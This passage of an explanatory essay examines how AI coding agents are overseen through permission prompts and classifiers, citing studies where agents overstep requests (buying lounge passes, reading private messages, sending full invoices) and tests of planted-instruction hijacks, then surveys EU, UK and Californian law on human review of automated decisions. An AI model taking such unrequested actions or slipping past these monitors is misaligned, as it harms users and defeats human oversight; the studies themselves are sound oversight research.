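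Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Auto mode's percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode prevented no harm.

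### Outside tests

Anthropic commissioned two outside groups to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, created artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier helps.

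*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, with much worse results than Anthropic's. In its 128 tasks, the user's goal was clear but the limits of their permission were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions, including some that it never sent to the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The paper attributes the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. Still, the results suggest that auto mode is much less reliable when the user's instructions are ambiguous, which is when asking the user would be most useful.

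Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared seven approval systems, including auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier. They point out that a command that clears temporary files in one project may delete source code in another. Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and judges the result before making the changes permanent. On one set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other six. Letting the classifier see an action's effects may therefore prevent more harm than asking the user more often.

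### Fewer prompts for the same actions

One experiment tested whether people judge an agent's actions better when they see fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only the ten that a model had passed to them, including all seven that went beyond the request.

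| | Prompts | Oversteps blocked | Requested actions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% | 142 seconds |
| Actions the model passed on | 10 | 53.9% | 96.9% | 120 seconds |

Oversteps made up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second, yet people in the second group blocked slightly fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The capture rate was 100%, so people in the second group were shown every overstep. The argument for deferral predicts that people will catch a larger share of oversteps when oversteps make up more of the prompts, but there is no sign of that here. However, the session was too short to test underload, and oversteps were common in both groups.

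A third group of 35 people set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the oversteps, and its members had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through.

### Approving less and interrupting more

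Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, before auto mode existed. New users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupted the agent in 5% of *turns* (the stretches of work between the user's messages), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

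As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to replace step-by-step approval with looser monitoring.

This doesn't show that they catch more mistakes. Users who approve each step can refuse an action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that part of the change may also reflect people adjusting the default settings. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and Nuro's engineer once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

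### When the user hasn't seen the earlier steps

A user who receives one prompt after an hour of unsupervised work may know little about the steps that led to it, whereas a radiologist who receives a deferred mammogram has the whole image. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the report contains the individual invoices.

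The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
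| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that many bad approvals come from missing information as well as inattention.

Users also know what they wanted, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A well-informed user should judge that better than any model, even one that understands the command better.

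Asking less often could give users time to use this knowledge. At 39 seconds each, reviewing 300 prompts with a full log would take more than three hours, while reviewing ten would take about six and a half minutes. But most current prompts show only the command on a single line, a design that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as giving users the least information.

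## Whether partial review meets a legal duty of human review

When a bank or an insurer uses selective deferral, the risk falls on other people, and some laws restrict decisions about people in which no human took part. The AI makes such a decision in every case it doesn't pass to a reviewer. High accuracy doesn't exempt these decisions, because whether the laws apply depends on how a decision was made and how seriously it affects the person.

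Some laws require human involvement in every case, some require it on request, and some require only a person who is able to oversee the system.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to have software alone make decisions that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example, but an agent's decision to edit a file usually falls outside the rule.

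There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, also need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

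By default, a human must review every significant case, though two of the exceptions require human review only on request. A lender can use selective deferral only if an exception covers the applications its software decides without human review.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the rule broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused the loan and SCHUFA had only supplied the score, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had decided anything. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision, "prohibited in principle", if banks give it a determining role, according to the CJEU's press release. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal almost every time, according to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023).

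The judgment suggests that Article 22 still applies to a bank whose employee confirms nearly every score. This is a problem for full review when reviewers approve by habit, and it could be one for deferred cases if reviewers see the AI's uncertain prediction and nearly always follow it. Hiding the prediction would prevent anchoring and make it easier to show that a person decided.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identified selective automation as a separate difficulty. An organisation may have adequate human input overall while some people's cases get none, and the overall level is of little use to those people.

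The EU may relax the rule slightly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, says member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's note on the second compromise, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender would then find it easier to justify letting its AI decide cases without human review.

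Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament should have one in February (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies as of December 2026.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

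Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI, such as software for credit assessment and recruitment, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The article requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

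Selective deferral can satisfy this kind of duty, but probably not if people review only the deferred cases. Overseers must be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", and they can't do that for cases the AI decided itself unless they can find and reopen them. An organisation would be in a much stronger position if it logged those cases, let staff reverse the decisions and audited samples of them. Courts haven't had to settle the question because the duty doesn't apply yet.

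An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI in products such as medical devices moved back 12 months to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the information site euaiact.com. Complying with Article 14 won't excuse a breach of Article 22, so a European lender will have to meet both.

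### The UK's right to challenge a decision

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*) when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

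This suits selective deferral much better, because most cases the AI decides itself need human review only on request. Sensitive data is again the exception. If clearing a patient counts as a significant decision, a screening programme whose software clears patients without human review may need their explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

The new rules don't apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", but the ICO's draft guidance makes it hard to claim such involvement for kept cases, which the AI decides without passing them to a reviewer. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) describes a reviewer who considers the relevant facts before the decision takes effect and has authority to change the result. The reviewer must do this for every decision. Spot checks aren't sufficient because they miss some decisions, and designing the system doesn't count either.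 Auditing a sample of kept cases or choosing the deferral threshold carefully therefore doesn't give every kept case meaningful human involvement.

The guidance isn't final. The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In a November 2026 report on advertising, the ICO still described the code as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

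### Insurance denials in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.

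An insurer therefore can't let its software issue a denial on its own, however confident the software is. Automated approvals carry less legal risk because the ban covers only denials, delays and modifications. They may still be unlawful because the Act also allows only clinicians to determine medical necessity, and an approval could count as such a determination.

| Rule | What it requires | Whether the AI may keep cases |
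|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human in every significant decision, with exceptions that mostly require a human on request | Only under an exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to oversee the system | Yes, if they can find and reverse kept cases |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A human on request, with tighter limits for sensitive data | Usually, with the safeguards |
| California's Act | A clinician in every denial, delay or modification | Not those decisions, but probably approvals |

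### Routing by outcome

California's Act points to a compromise, *routing by outcome*, in which the AI decides alone when its answer favours the person and a human reviews every adverse decision. The usual deferral rule routes cases by the AI's confidence instead.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, and its software is either confident or unsure about each one. (These numbers are invented.)

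| The software's answer | Applications | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, confident | 6,500 | 65 |
| Approve, unsure | 500 | 150 |
| Refuse, unsure | 500 | 150 |
| Refuse, confident | 2,500 | 50 |

Routing by confidence sends reviewers the 1,000 cases the software is unsure about, which contain 300 of the 415 errors. But the software also wrongly refuses 50 applicants whose files no one reviews. Routing by outcome sends reviewers all 3,000 refusals. These include all 200 wrongful refusals, but the other 215 errors are wrongful approvals, which go through unreviewed.

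The lender could combine the two by reviewing every refusal and the uncertain approvals. Reviewers would then see 350 errors in 3,500 cases. But most of those cases would be confident refusals, of which only 2% are wrong, so some of the underload that deferral was meant to reduce would return.

Without a rule, organisations may review favourable decisions more closely than rejections. The ICO examined recruitment software that scores job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

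Routing by outcome treats good and bad outcomes differently, but the law doesn't always do so. Binns and Veale ask whether a decision's significance depends on its potential effects or only on its actual ones. Under the ICO's draft guidance, approving a benefit or a visa has a legal effect, just as refusing one does, so a public body that automated only the approvals would still fall under the UK rules. For police and other law enforcement, however, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a section of the UK's Data Protection Act, counts a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse.

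It can also be hard to tell which decisions are favourable. A benefits office may approve a claim but harm the claimant by paying too little. Risk triage in medical screening also routes cases by outcome, but its favourable result, an all-clear, does the most harm when it is wrong.

### The case for accuracy

Suppose one of the 50 wrongly refused applicants is a woman whom the software has confused with a bankrupt person of the same name. The software's confidence is 99.9%, so no human sees her application if cases are routed by confidence.

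Supporters of deferral can reply that a legal duty of review might not have helped her. Reviewers of a reliable system often become inattentive, and the ICO's example shows how a required review can become just a glance and a click. If reviewers who check everything catch half the errors, she loses a 50% chance of a correction under deferral.

Other people gain from that loss. In the worked example with 100,000 cases, deferral led to 150 more errors than full review among the cases the AI kept, but 210 fewer among those it passed to reviewers. The 210 people spared an error matter as much as the woman who lost her loan, even though nobody could have named them in advance.

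This argument is strong if the assumptions about attention hold, but it treats one person's loss as interchangeable with another's. That is harder to accept when the same kinds of people keep losing. Jones and colleagues found that confident errors can be concentrated in a group for which the AI has learned a misleading shortcut. Members of that group may repeatedly lose their chance of review so that other people's cases get more attention.

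In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered several justifications for such a right and found that none supports a general right. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. That right would protect people from software that overstates its confidence, but it wouldn't help this applicant, who could be the one in 1,000 whose case even perfectly calibrated software gets wrong.

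### The case for a human judgement

The opposing argument is that an organisation owes each person consideration by a human. The legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, a loan applicant has a complaint if no person considered her application, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer.

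Nominal review also fails this test, because a manager who glances at a red score and clicks "reject" hasn't considered the applicant. The argument therefore supports review by someone with the time and authority to reach a different answer, not review of every case as such. A lender may be able to afford that kind of review only for some cases.

Even a careful reviewer might also have refused the applicant's loan, because her file contains a bankruptcy that only she knows belongs to someone else. A right to human intervention on request lets her explain this to a person who can change the decision. For this error, that right may well protect her better than a routine check of the same misleading file. But the lender has to tell her that software made the decision and how to challenge it, and some people won't have the time or confidence to do so.

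Selective deferral is compatible with a weaker version of the argument, which requires only an accountable decision-maker. A named manager could approve the deferral rule, answer for its mistakes and pay compensation. The manager could explain to the applicant why the lender trusts its software at 99.9% confidence, but could not explain why the lender refused her in particular until someone had opened her file.

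A right to challenge a decision helps only people who know they have something to challenge. The refused applicant knows this, but a woman whose mammogram the software has wrongly cleared has no reason to ask for a radiologist. Routing cases by outcome would also have left her images unread. Like the applicant, she could object that no person had judged her case, but a radiologist's hurried glance would help her only if it found the cancer. In screening, the accuracy argument is therefore stronger than that objection.
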